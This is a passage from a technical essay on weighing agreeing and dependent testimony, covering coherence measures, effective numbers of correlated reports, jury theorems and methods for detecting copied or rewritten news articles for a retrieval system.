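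Poston compares this to assuming that a coin is fair and then seeing 723 heads in 1,000 flips. Someone who is certain that the coin is fair can never learn otherwise by ordinary Bayesian updating. Poston adopts a rule from Christopher Meacham that lets people return to their underlying standards of evidence and revise their starting assumptions. This describes well how people come to take a pattern seriously, but it avoids the theorem by changing the prior. A hearer who had given the coin a small chance of being biased would not have needed the rule, because each head would already have been slight evidence of bias.

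Huemer later proposed another response, which he summarises in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*. Coherentists can drop the assumption that the witnesses' reports are independent given whether the claim is true. They need only assume that, once one witness has asserted the claim, the other is more likely to agree if it is true than if it is false.

Suppose, in the example with ten candidates, there is a 0.1 chance that two pages both come from people who know who got the job. Otherwise, both come from people who always name a wrong candidate, each picking one independently at random. A single page naming a candidate then leaves that candidate's probability unchanged, because the page is equally likely to name them whether or not they got the job. But if both pages name the same person, the likelihood ratio is 9 and that person's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5. So BonJour's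 intuition can be right when witnesses are either all reliable or all unreliable.

Huemer points out the awkward consequence that a claim also becomes more probable when neither witness asserts it. In the example, two pages that both fail to name a candidate raise that candidate's probability from 0.10 to 0.11. The proposed remedy is to redefine a lack of credibility, so that a witness lacks it if their report has no effect when the other witness doesn't make the same report. This condition is too easy to satisfy, because it would count ordinary, partly reliable sources as having no credibility. If two pages each have reliability 0.7, and one reports the resignation while the other denies it, the prior stays unchanged, although either report alone would change belief.

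*Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (Duddy, 2013) shows that the impossibility results also don't apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. Suppose two sources report that the executive has resigned, and each is equally likely to be a truth-teller or a liar about it, independently of the other. Each also says which of ten rooms the board met in. Truth-tellers know the room and liars guess. A single report of a resignation and a meeting in room 4 has a probability of 0.05 whether or not the executive has resigned, so belief in the resignation stays at 0.2.

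If both sources report a resignation and name room 4, either both are truth-tellers and the board met there, or both are liars who guessed the same room. These reports are ten times as probable if the executive has resigned as if the executive is staying, so belief in the resignation rises to 0.71. The reports are independent given both the resignation and the room, but not given the resignation alone, because true accounts must match on the room.

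The theorem as Huemer stated it doesn't apply here, but agreement still doesn't create credibility from nothing. One report already raises the probability that the board met in room 4 from 0.10 to 0.28, so each source carried some information about the room, though not about the resignation. The result also depends on the sources not having communicated, since copying would produce matching details too.

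### Measuring coherence

So far the reports have agreed completely or not at all, but pages often agree only in part. Bovens and Hartmann give the example of a search for a corpse in Tokyo on a map of 100 equally likely squares. In one case, one source puts it in squares 41 to 60 and another in squares 51 to 70. In a second case, the sources say 50 to 60 and 51 to 61. The overlap is squares 51 to 60 both times, but the second pair fits together better. If each source has a 0.7 probability of giving its report when the report is true and 0.3 when it is false, the probability that the corpse lies in the overlap is 0.32 in the first case and 0.37 in the second. It would be 0.38 if both sources had named exactly squares 51 to 60. Bovens and Hartmann measure coherence by dividing the actual probability by this best-case value. They find that some sets of reports can't be ranked, because the order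 changes with the reliability of the sources.

The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji proposed a simpler measure in 1999:

C(A₁, …, Aₙ) = P(A₁ and … and Aₙ) / [P(A₁) × … × P(Aₙ)]

Shogenji's measure of coherence divides the probability that all the claims are true by what that probability would be if the claims were independent, so independent claims score 1. If a robbery has ten equally likely suspects, two witnesses who both name Steve score 0.1/0.01, or 10, while two who both say "Steve, Martin or David" score only 3.3. A rival measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is, and gives both pairs the maximum score of 1. Olsson suggests that Shogenji's measure captures how striking an agreement is. Schippers (2014), in *Coherence, striking agreement, and reliability*, argues that only agreement itself should be called coherence, and that the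 effect of specificity should be considered separately.

Both measures use only the content of the reports, so they give the same score to five independent reports as to five copies of one report. If the resignation has a prior probability of 0.2, five reports of it have a Shogenji score of 625 in either case.

Olsson proved in 2005 that, even for independent reports, no coherence measure based on content alone can guarantee that more coherent reports are more likely to be true, unless it gives every case the same score. His proof covers two witnesses who make the same claim, uses the same assumptions about randomisers as the line-up, and holds the witnesses' reliability fixed. For example, suppose one claim has a prior of 0.1 and another has a prior of 0.3. If each witness has a 0.4 chance of being a truth-teller, two agreeing reports raise the probability of the first claim to 0.87 and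 the second to 0.82. If that chance is 0.1, the probabilities are 0.33 and 0.45. The order reverses, so a measure that ranks either claim as more coherent will be wrong at one of these two levels of reliability.

The same assumptions lead to a different conclusion about the witnesses' reliability. When two witnesses agree on a claim with a prior of 0.8, trust in each rises only from 0.40 to 0.42. At a prior of 0.1 it rises to 0.75, and at 0.01 to 0.96. Here a higher Shogenji score always means more trust. Schubert and Olsson call such a measure "reliability conducive". They report that Shogenji's measure has this property in several standard cases, including any number of witnesses who make the same claim, and add a proof for witnesses who are either all reliable or all unreliable.

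More coherent reports do not always justify more trust in the witnesses. Schubert showed this with three statements that can't all be true, although any two of them support each other. The contradiction lowers trust in witnesses who were trusted to begin with, but raises it in witnesses who weren't, because two of them may well be right. Three unrelated statements would leave trust unchanged, so no ranking of the two sets by coherence can match the change in trust in every case. Still, a website that independently matches others on specific, unlikely claims is probably a good source, even where the probability of a particular claim remains uncertain.

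A system might also distrust evidence that fits badly with the rest. In simulations by Trpin and Justin, agents that treated a drop in coherence as a warning sign formed more accurate beliefs when the evidence was noisy, but the strategy tended to mislead them when the evidence was systematically biased.

### Do people weigh coherence in this way?

Jurors pay attention to coherence. Schubert and Olsson cite Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's story model, in which jurors build competing narratives from the evidence and choose one partly for its coherence. They also cite 1999 research by Brewer and colleagues, in which witnesses gained credibility when they agreed with each other, but gained more when they were consistent with their own earlier statements. That ordering is questionable under the formula for independent reports, because a witness who repeats a story may only be repeating a mistake.

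Harris and Hahn (2009), in *Bayesian rationality in evaluating multiple testimonies*, compared people's judgements about whether to believe a set of testimonies with a version of Bayes' theorem that separates the effect of coherence from the effects of prior belief and witness reliability. Their results suggest that participants responded to all three factors. People can respond to a factor and still give it too much or too little weight, so the results are better evidence that people consider the right factors than that they would arrive at 0.95 for five agreeing pages.

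## How much dependent reports should count

The figure of 0.95 for five agreeing pages holds only if each page's reporter had a separate source. The pages may instead all repeat one agency story, and Bara proves that no rule based on their text alone can always tell these two cases apart. If the system does know how the pages are related, how much they should count as evidence depends on the kind of link.

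Outlets may reprint the same story, or several reporters may interview the same contact, each with some chance of misunderstanding. Outlets may also gather their news separately but share a weakness, such as an owner who wants the executive gone. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, point out that sources can show the same pattern of agreement whether they share evidence, confer with each other or have a common background, but each case needs its own calculation.

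### Copies

If four outlets reprint the agency's story, all five pages will report a resignation whenever the agency does. The chance of this is 0.7 if the executive has resigned and 0.3 if not, so the likelihood ratio is still 2.33 and the probability of a resignation is still 0.37. More copies would not change either number.

Summaries, translations and rewrites are subject to the same limit. Under what Bara calls the "no-minting" principle, reports produced only from a piece of evidence can't contain more information about the world than that evidence did. But an editor who phones the company before reprinting the story has done some reporting, so the new page is not a copy. Even a language model told only to paraphrase may add information by correcting a mistake using what it learned in training.

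### Several accounts of one source

An earlier example had a contact who is right with probability 0.75 and a reporter who correctly passes on the contact's words with probability 0.9, which together gave the page its reliability of 0.7. Now suppose that five such reporters interview the same contact, who tells them all the same thing. All five will report a resignation if the contact said so and no reporter made a mistake, or if the contact denied it and every reporter got it wrong:

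P(5 yes | resigned) = 0.75 × 0.9⁵ + 0.25 × 0.1⁵

P(5 yes | staying) = 0.25 × 0.9⁵ + 0.75 × 0.1⁵

The likelihood ratio is almost exactly 3, and the probability of a resignation rises to 0.43. Most of the gain over a single page comes from the second reporter, who raises the probability from 0.37 to 0.42. Two matching accounts leave little doubt about what the contact said, and more accounts can't make the contact more reliable. The contact's own likelihood ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so no number of interviews with the contact can raise the combined ratio above 3, far below the 36 that the system needs.

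If the root were a regulatory filing that is right 99% of the time, its likelihood ratio would be 99. One faithful copy would raise the probability of a resignation to 0.96, so the system could answer.

### The effective number of reports

When reports give numbers, a short formula describes this limit. Suppose several analysts estimate a company's revenue from the same accounts. The accounts differ from the true revenue by a random error with variance σ² (variance is the average squared size of an error that is zero on average). Each analyst then adds a separate reading error with variance ν². Averaging *m* estimates shrinks the reading errors, but it can't shrink the error in the accounts, which every estimate contains:

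variance of the average = σ² + ν²/m

If each analyst had used a separate set of equally noisy accounts, averaging *k* estimates would have given a variance of (σ² + ν²)/k. The effective number of reports is the *k* at which the two variances are equal. Let ρ be σ²/(σ² + ν²), the share of an estimate's error variance that comes from the accounts. This is also the correlation between two analysts' errors. Then

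effective number = m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

With ρ = 0 all *m* reports count in full, and with ρ = 1 they count as one. At ρ = 0.5, five reports are worth 1.67 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.98. As *m* grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ, so even with a weak correlation of ρ = 0.1, no number of reports can be worth more than ten independent ones.

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied such limits for sources with jointly normal errors and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". Bara shows that the formula is exact for normally distributed errors if all reports are equally noisy and every pair is equally correlated.

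Search results often break the last condition. If nine pages copy one agency story and a tenth has its own source, the ten pages are worth two independent reports. But the average correlation between pairs of pages is 0.8, so the formula gives only 1.22. It is safer to group pages by original source first and apply the formula within each group.

### Exact weights for yes-or-no reports

The formula is only approximate for yes-or-no reports. For the five interviews with one contact, the correlation between the reporters' errors is 0.57, so the formula counts the interviews as 1.52 independent reports, which would raise the probability of a resignation to 0.48. Their exact likelihood ratio is 3, which is equivalent to only 1.30 independent reports and raises the probability to 0.43.

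Shao and colleagues calculated exact weights for a similar arrangement. In their tests, two independent sources each lead to three reports. Each source is right with some probability, and each report may misstate its source. The table covers four levels of correlation between reports from the same source, with each report's reliability fixed at 0.65. The last two columns show the average squared distance between the correct posterior and the results of two simple rules.

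| Correlation within a source | Exact worth of three agreeing reports | Worth by the formula for numbers | Error if every report counts in full | Error if only each source's first report counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.0447 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 0.0092 | 0.0235 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 0.0209 | 0.0117 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0296 | 0 |

When the correlation between reports is 0.3, the second agreeing report adds about half as much as an independent one would, and the third adds less than a fifth as much. At a correlation of 0.6, the third adds almost nothing.

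A count-once rule, which gives each root the weight of one report, is therefore exact for copies and too cautious for anything else. Counting every report in full produces a smaller error at a correlation of 0.3, and counting once produces a smaller error at 0.6. A system that doesn't know the correlation has no default that avoids both overcounting and undercounting, though the two mistakes may not be equally harmful. Overcounting can lead it to give a wrong answer, while undercounting more often makes it abstain when it could have answered.

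Which report is counted also matters. If two of a source's reports say yes and one says no, together they count as exactly one yes at any correlation below 1. A yes and a no from the same source cancel out, because one of them must have misstated the source, and such a pair is equally likely whatever the source said. A rule that keeps only the first report may keep the one that disagrees with the other two. Counting the majority answer from each source once avoids this, and cuts the error at a correlation of 0.3 from 0.0235 to 0.0052.

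### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Language models that read the same document may also make the same mistakes. Bara tested this with a small model that read short memos about companies' quarterly revenue. The companies were fictional, so the model couldn't have learned the answers in training. Each memo gave one segment's revenue outright, another's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth over the previous quarter. The model had to work out the total. The figures in the memos differed from the true revenue, typically by about 50 on an average of 500.

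When Bara combined repeated readings as if they were independent, coverage (the share of calculated ranges that contained the true value) fell from 94.0% with one reading to 40.0% with 16 and 26.3% with 32. The target was 95%. The extra readings made the range much narrower but hardly improved the estimate at its centre. When each of the 16 readings came from a separate memo about the same company, coverage was 92.7%. So coverage fell because the repeated readings were wrongly treated as independent, not because there were many of them.

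Allowing for the shared memo helped a great deal, but coverage still fell as low as 85.0%. The formula for the effective number assumed that reading errors were unrelated, but the model tended to repeat its mistakes on a given memo. Bara estimated the correlation between these errors at 0.719. Counting the shared part of the reading error as part of the memo's error raises ρ from 0.33 to 0.81. 32 readings then count as 1.22 independent reports instead of 2.85, and no number of readings can count as more than 1.23.

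With this correction, coverage stayed between 94.0% and 95.3% for every number of readings. Bara decided to try the correction only after the simpler one had failed, but estimated the correlation from 100 companies that were not in the test. The figure of 0.719 comes from one small model doing one kind of arithmetic, so other models and tasks may have very different ceilings. The good result with 16 separate memos suggests that using one model for all the reading is less of a problem when the documents are independent.

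### Why a larger jury may not help

The same limit undermines an argument for trusting large groups. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if jurors err independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time in a jury of five and more than 99% of the time in a jury of 51.

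Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that real juries don't meet the independence condition. Jurors hear the same witnesses and see the same exhibits. Their votes depend on this evidence, which depends on what happened. In their 2002 working paper, they imagine that the wind carries an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, where it would mislead any number of competent jurors.

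Their model assumes that each juror has a better-than-even chance of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would, and that jurors misread it independently of one another. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal observer, so its chance of being right about the defendant approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. If the evidence is weak and the standard of proof is high, no jury of any size can establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

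The five reporters and their contact fit this model. A majority of the five reports the truth 74.6% of the time, and a majority of a larger group could never exceed 75%, because the contact is wrong a quarter of the time. If five reporters were each right 70% of the time on separate evidence, their majority would be right 84% of the time.

Earlier work on dependence between jurors mostly looked at the influence of opinion leaders. According to Dietrich and List, moderate dependence in those models usually slowed the approach to certainty but did not prevent it. In their own model, the limit is below certainty because additional jurors bring no new evidence.

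A retrieval system can search again, whereas courts forbid jurors to gather their own evidence. Suppose the system found four contacts who were each right 75% of the time and had unrelated errors, and it had an exact record of what each had said. If all four agreed, their statements would have a combined likelihood ratio of 81 and pass the cut-off.

### When one source is better than five

Agreement has counted for more from separate sources in every case so far, but Bovens and Hartmann found an exception in their model of truth-tellers and randomisers. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* compares repeated positive results from one scientific instrument with the same number from several instruments, when the scientist doesn't know whether any of them works.

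Suppose a source has only a 0.1 chance of being a truth-teller, and a randomiser says yes half the time. Five yeses from five separate sources have a likelihood ratio of (0.55/0.45)⁵, or 2.7. If one source gives all five, either it is a truth-teller or it is a randomiser that happened to say yes five times:

P(5 yes | true) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5⁵

P(5 yes | false) = 0.9 × 0.5⁵

The ratio is 4.6. From the usual prior of 0.2, the probability of a resignation rises to 0.53 with one source but only to 0.41 with five.

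A randomiser says yes five times in a row only once in 32 attempts, so five yeses from a single source are good evidence that it is a truth-teller. Trust in that source rises from 0.1 to 0.42. Five separate sources give only one answer each, which is little evidence about whether any of them is reliable, and trust in each falls to 0.07. A single source has the advantage only when initial trust is low. When the chance of a truth-teller is 0.4, as in the running example, five separate sources have a likelihood ratio of 69, compared with 22 for a single source.

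The exception also assumes that the randomiser makes a fresh guess each time, as a faulty instrument with random noise might. Sources on the web seldom behave this way. A newspaper that ran a false story on Monday doesn't decide at random whether to run it again on Tuesday. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) replaces randomisers with systematically biased sources, which always say yes or always say no. If a source is unreliable, its first yes shows which way it leans, and later ones add no information. The table gives likelihood ratios for all three cases, with a 0.1 chance that a source is a truth-teller and a 0.5 chance that an unreliable source says yes or leans towards yes.

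| Number of yeses | Separate sources | One source, fresh guess each time | One source that repeats itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 1.49 | 1.44 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.89 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 2.73 | 4.56 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 7.44 | 114.78 | 1.22 |

In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier prove that two positive reports from biased sources always support a hypothesis more strongly if the sources' reliabilities are independent. There are exceptions when the sources are only partly independent. In Claveau's earlier model, the exceptions occurred only when sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable. Claveau and Grenier found others, among reports on different consequences of a hypothesis, where the sources were probably reliable. They conclude that the preference for varied evidence is at best a rule of thumb.

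The same arithmetic applies to five different outlets that are all reliable or all unreliable together. If unreliable outlets would each guess separately, their agreement is strong evidence that they are reliable, and the ratio is 4.6. If they would all print the owner's preferred story, the ratio is 1.22. To set a weight, the system therefore needs information about what the outlets would print if they were unreliable, as well as whether they share an owner.

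Reports from a single doubtful source can even weaken each other. Bovens and Hartmann show this for an instrument that tests two different consequences of a hypothesis. Suppose a gossip site has a 0.3 chance of being reliable and, if unreliable, confirms any rumour with probability 0.6, whether or not it is true. The site reports that the executive has cleared out the office, then that the executive missed a board meeting. Each event happens in 30% of resignations and 5% of other cases, independently of the other event. The first report raises the probability of a resignation from 0.20 to 0.227, and the second lowers it to 0.216. Both events are unlikely even if the executive has resigned, so a site that confirms both is more likely to be unreliable.

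### Sources that consult each other

Reading someone else's report can also make a source more accurate. *Integrating dependent evidence* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2018) gives the example of two experts, Bailey and Campbell, who investigate whether sabotage caused a plane crash. Sabotage has a prior probability of 0.5, and each expert working alone is wrong 20% of the time. If Bailey sees Campbell's report before finishing, Bailey's error rate falls to 10% when Campbell is right and rises to 40% when Campbell is wrong.

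Bailey is now right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. Someone who hears only that Bailey found sabotage should therefore assign sabotage a probability of 0.84, compared with 0.80 if Bailey had worked alone. Suppose they then learn that Campbell's report denies sabotage. If the two experts had worked independently, their reports would cancel out and leave the probability at 0.50. But Bailey saw Campbell's denial and disagreed anyway, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if there was sabotage and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 if there wasn't, so the probability of sabotage should be 0.60. Independent reports are stronger evidence of sabotage only when both experts find it, giving a probability of 0.94 compared with 0.90.

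Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Dependencies in evidential reports*, prove more generally that dependence can be an advantage when reports are incomplete or contradict each other. But the size and even the direction of the effect depend on how consultation changes the error rates. In the 2018 study, 200 people estimated how often Bailey would be wrong after seeing Campbell's report. Their median answers were 15% if Campbell was right and 36% if Campbell was wrong, which would make Bailey's report alone worth 0.81, barely more than without the consultation. Their average answers, 21% and 38%, would make it worth only 0.76. An outlet that denies an agency's story after reading and checking it may thus deserve more weight than one that never saw the story, but only if the check was real.

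The participants often missed such advantages. When the experts contradicted each other, people's choice of the better arrangement matched their own estimates only 36% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among the three options. People who prefer independent reports may also still give independence the wrong weight. In *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch had 465 people judge whether a warehouse fire was arson. Most preferred to hear from an investigator who hadn't seen the first investigator's report, yet their beliefs moved about as much after a report from one who had. This may be partly because everyone saw both reports and had to imagine not having seen one of them.

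Dependence is harder to handle when one report summarises others. Pilditch and colleagues (2025) imagine two friends who each pass on a weather forecast to a third, Danny, who then predicts a storm. The forecasts are right 80% of the time, and each friend relays them correctly 80% of the time. Someone who starts with a probability of 0.5 for a storm and hears from both friends directly should raise it to 0.82 if the friends heard separate forecasts, and to 0.76 if they heard the same one. For someone who hears only from Danny, the probability in the example is the same in both cases, and the researchers argue that a Bayesian model can't be used to determine how much difference the shared forecast should make.

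That result partly reflects the numbers chosen for Danny. If Danny predicted a storm only when both friends did, the prediction would have a likelihood ratio of 4.5 with separate forecasts and 3.25 with a shared one. But the calculation requires knowing how Danny combines the friends' predictions. An article that cites "several reports" of the resignation raises the same difficulty, because its weight as evidence depends on where those reports came from and how many the writer needed to see before publishing.

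## Telling copies from independent reports

A system must be able to tell copies, shared contacts and common owners apart to weight them correctly. Usually it has only the text of the five pages and a rough estimate of how reliable such pages are, with no record of who spoke to whom.

### Why the reports alone are not enough

Bara proves this with just two reports. A claim is as likely to be true as false, and two reports with reliability *p*, somewhere between 0.5 and 1, both assert it. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability of the claim is *p*. If the reports are independent, it is p²/[p² + (1 − p)²], which is higher. A rule that sees only the reports and their reliability receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer in both. The two correct answers differ by

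D = p(1 − p)(2p − 1) / [p² + (1 − p)²]

and no single number can be closer than D/2 to both of them. At a reliability of 0.7 the correct answers are 0.70 and 0.845, so any rule will be off by at least 0.072 in one of the two cases. Choosing the answer at random doesn't help, because its average distances from the two correct answers still add up to at least D.

The gap is much wider with five pages. In the running example, the correct probability is 0.37 if the pages are copies and 0.95 if they are independent reports. Any rule that gives the same answer in both cases must be off by at least 0.29 in one of them. The system should abstain when the pages are copies and answer when they are independent.

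If half of all pairs of reports in Bara's example are copies, counting both pairs that agree and pairs that don't, a rule that answers 0.753 whenever both reports assert the claim is calibrated on average. But its answer is 0.05 too high for every copied pair and 0.09 too low for every independent pair. The rule also stops being calibrated as soon as the share of copies changes, and anyone who controls a few websites can change that share by posting copies.

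### Unanimity as evidence of copying

Suppose the system thinks, before reading the five pages, that they are equally likely to be copies of one story or independent reports. It might then be tempted to average 0.37 and 0.95 and arrive at 0.66. That would be a mistake, because copies always agree and independent pages often don't:

P(5 yes | copies) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38

P(5 yes | independent) = 0.2 × 0.7⁵ + 0.8 × 0.3⁵ = 0.036

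Unanimity is almost eleven times as probable if the reports are copies as it is if they are independent, so it raises the probability of copying from 0.5 to 0.38/(0.38 + 0.036), or 0.91. The probability of a resignation is 0.37 if the reports are copies and 0.95 if they are independent, so the overall probability is 0.91 × 0.37 + 0.09 × 0.95, or only 0.42.

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of pages. The last column starts from a 1% chance of copying instead of even odds.

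| Agreeing pages | Probability of copying (before: 0.50) | Probability of a resignation | Probability of a resignation, if copying started at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| 20 | over 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

In both cases, more agreement eventually lowers confidence. Even with a 1% chance of copying, the probability peaks at six pages, just below the 0.9 cut-off, and ten agreeing pages give no more support than three. Five agreeing pages justify an answer only if the initial chance of copying is below 0.8%.

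The calculation assumes that either all the pages are copies or none are, that copies are exact, that every story has a reliability of 0.7, and that copying is equally likely whether or not the executive has resigned. The first assumption has the odd consequence that a dissenting page would make the resignation more credible. If four pages report the resignation and one denies it, they can't all be copies, so the calculation treats them all as independent and gives a probability of 0.76. But the four might still be copies of one story, in which case the denial cancels that story and the probability is 0.20. A system that allowed for both possibilities would give a probability between 0.20 and 0.76.

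*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found the same reversal in tests with hidden faults. In its model of a police line-up, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But 1% of line-ups are badly run, and in those, witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt begins to fall after three unanimous identifications, and it never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree. The researchers see a precedent in the Talmud, which says that the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, acquitted any defendant whom all its judges found guilty.

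In that model, a badly run line-up provides no evidence about guilt, so a long series of identifications eventually brings the probability of guilt back to its starting value. Copies together provide as much evidence as one report, so the probability of the resignation falls only to 0.37, not to its starting value of 0.20.

An audit of Tencent's search assistant by Zhao and colleagues offers one estimate of the chance of copying. Of the 256 answers, 229 cited at least two supporting sources, and in 85 of those, or 37%, the sources didn't trace back to two independent roots. This rate comes from sources that already agreed, so it includes the effect of agreement, and a weighted average is correct here. It gives 0.37 × 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.95, or 0.73. That is still below the cut-off, even though it is a generous figure, since the calculation assumes five separate roots and the audit required only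 two. The audited answers were all correct, and false claims may spread differently.

A system can do better if it has evidence about the particular pages it is judging. If copying and independence start out equally likely, five agreeing pages pass the cut-off only if that evidence is at least about 125 times as probable for independent pages as for copies.

### Shared errors

Shared mistakes can reveal copying. Two accurate, independent sources will often give the same correct answer, but they will seldom make the same mistake if many different mistakes are possible. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) turns this into a test for pairs of sources that answer many of the same questions. Let *ε* be the chance that a source working alone gets an answer wrong, *n* the number of possible wrong answers, and *c* the share of its answers that a copier copies.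 Each question then multiplies the odds of copying by a factor that depends on how the two answers compare. The last column of the table uses *ε* = 0.3, *n* = 9 and *c* = 0.8.

| The two sources give | Factor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| the same correct answer | (1 − ε + cε)/(1 − ε) | 1.34 |
| the same wrong answer | (cn + ε − cε)/ε | 24.2 |
| different answers | 1 − c | 0.2 |

If copying and independence start out equally likely, five shared correct answers raise the probability of copying to 0.81. If one of the five shared answers is wrong, the probability rises to 0.99 instead. A shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by 24.2, but this factor drops to 2.9 when only one wrong answer is possible, as on a yes-or-no question.

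The test can't be applied without knowing which answers are wrong, and that depends on which sources copied. The researchers' algorithm therefore alternates between estimating which answers are wrong and estimating which sources copied. In their example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Source 1 is right about all five, while sources 4 and 5 have copied source 3 and added a few errors of their own. A majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong.

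In the first round the algorithm uses only how often the sources agree, so it estimates the probability of copying between sources 1 and 2 at 0.87. It discounts suspected copies and votes again. The answers that sources 1 and 2 share now win, and the probability that one copied the other falls to 0.18. The probability of copying stays at 0.97 or above among sources 3, 4 and 5, which share mistakes. The algorithm now gets four of the five employers right, and a version that also estimates each source's accuracy gets the fifth. The discount has to apply from the first round, because otherwise the copied mistakes win the vote and are treated as shared correct answers.

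When copying is only suspected, the discount gives an effective number of reports. Each source counts in proportion to the chance that it answered independently of the sources already counted. If three sources agree, each pair has a 0.4 chance of being linked, and copiers copy 80% of the time, the three count as 1 + 0.68 + 0.46 = 2.14 votes. An exact calculation over every possible pattern of copying gives 2.08.

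This test needs a long record of answers, but a search about one resignation returns only one answer per page. Incidental details in the articles could serve as the other questions. If all five pages misspell the successor's name in the same way, they very probably have a common source. A lack of shared mistakes is much weaker evidence of independence, since the original story may not have contained any. Two sources can also easily make the same common mistake separately, such as giving an out-of-date job title. Dong and colleagues offer an extension that gives such errors less weight.

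When two sources give the same correct detail, the match can be evidence of both credibility and copying. In Duddy's example, two sources that named the same boardroom gained credibility because they had not communicated. If they might have communicated, the match would also be evidence that one copied the other.

### Shared text

Much copying in the news is easier to find because outlets reprint stories almost word for word. Metales and colleagues randomly sampled 200,000 English articles published between 2017 and 2019 by 6,877 outlets. They split the start of each article into overlapping five-word sequences. They counted two articles from different outlets as near-copies if the articles shared at least an estimated 60% of their combined distinct sequences.

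This linked 37,705 articles (the 18.9% mentioned earlier) into 12,243 groups. Most groups covered only two outlets, but 165 covered between 11 and 50. The true rate is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the full collection and left out copies of many articles.

To learn what lay behind the matches, the researchers classified 150 linked pairs:

| Link between the two articles | Pairs |
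|---|---|
| Same news-agency story | 52 |
| Outlets with the same owner sharing content | 40 |
| Other licensed content, such as columns | 22 |
| Same press release | 8 |
| One outlet republishing another's article | 1 |
| False match | 27 |

An AI assistant drafted these labels. Without seeing the drafts, two of the researchers then labelled 100 pairs, most of them linked, and agreed every time on whether one article really depended on the other or on a common source. All the false matches came from standard text such as login notices. Deleting lines that appeared in at least 20 articles raised the share of correct matches from 82% to 97%, but it also lost seven real matches. A system that looked only for agency credits would miss more than half of the real links in the table.

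The researchers also made copies of 200 articles to see how many the method would catch. They edited one set as a client newspaper might, by removing the dateline, the agency credit, the first line and the last 30% of the text. The method linked 92% of these to their originals. They then prompted three language models (phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) to reword each story while keeping every fact, name and number. The method linked none of these 600 rewrites to their originals.

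### Rewritten copies

A rewrite changes the words but usually keeps the names and figures, while a reporter working independently tends to find another witness or another number. Metales and colleagues therefore measured what share of the names, numbers, dates and quotations in a later article were missing from the earlier one, and called the later article a copy if the share was below 40%. This entity test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, 90% of Gemini's and 81% of Llama's. When they told phi4 to add three or four invented details to each story, the test still caught 74%.

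The test wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs that two of the researchers had both labelled as independent reports of the same event. But it flagged only 17% of 63 pairs of real articles that drew on the same source. Journalists who rework an agency story or a press release usually add their own names and figures, and the typical reworked article looked much more like independent reporting than like a model's rewrite. Comparing five-word sequences separated these pairs from independent ones better than comparing names did, because some journalists keep long passages of the original, but no single test did well on every kind of copy.

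A positive result is therefore strong evidence of copying, but a negative one may be very weak evidence of independence. The next table shows how much a negative result on all five pages raises the probability of the resignation from 0.42, if copying and independence start out equally likely. It assumes that every page resting on the same source is a pure copy on this question, that the entity test wrongly flags 1% of independent pages, and that the text comparison flags none of them. The last two columns differ in whether the test misses all the copies together or each one separately.

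| Suspected copies and test | Share of copies flagged | Resignation, if misses come together | Resignation, if misses are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited reprints, text comparison | 92% | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Model rewrites, text comparison | 0% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Model rewrites, entity test | 91% | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Model rewrites with invented details, entity test | 74% | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Journalists' rewrites, entity test | 17% | 0.43 | 0.46 |

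The true value probably lies between the last two columns. Metales and colleagues had phi4 write ten rewrites of each of 20 articles, and the entity test missed 6% of them. If the misses had been independent, 46% of the articles should have had at least one missed rewrite, but only 15% did. The misses were therefore concentrated in a few articles, though the test still detected many of the rewrites of those articles. For journalists' rewrites, the pattern of misses hardly matters because the test result provides almost no evidence either way.

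A language model can also test directly whether one text depends on another. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Representational Similarity*, measure how much easier a suspicious text becomes to predict when the model has the possible source in front of it:

gain = log [P(text | source) / P(text)]

If the text reuses the source, a model should predict its words better after reading the source. Stock phrases add little to this gain because the model predicts them well even without the source. When the researchers replaced parts of the source with unrelated news, the gain decreased for reused passages and stayed near zero for newly written ones.

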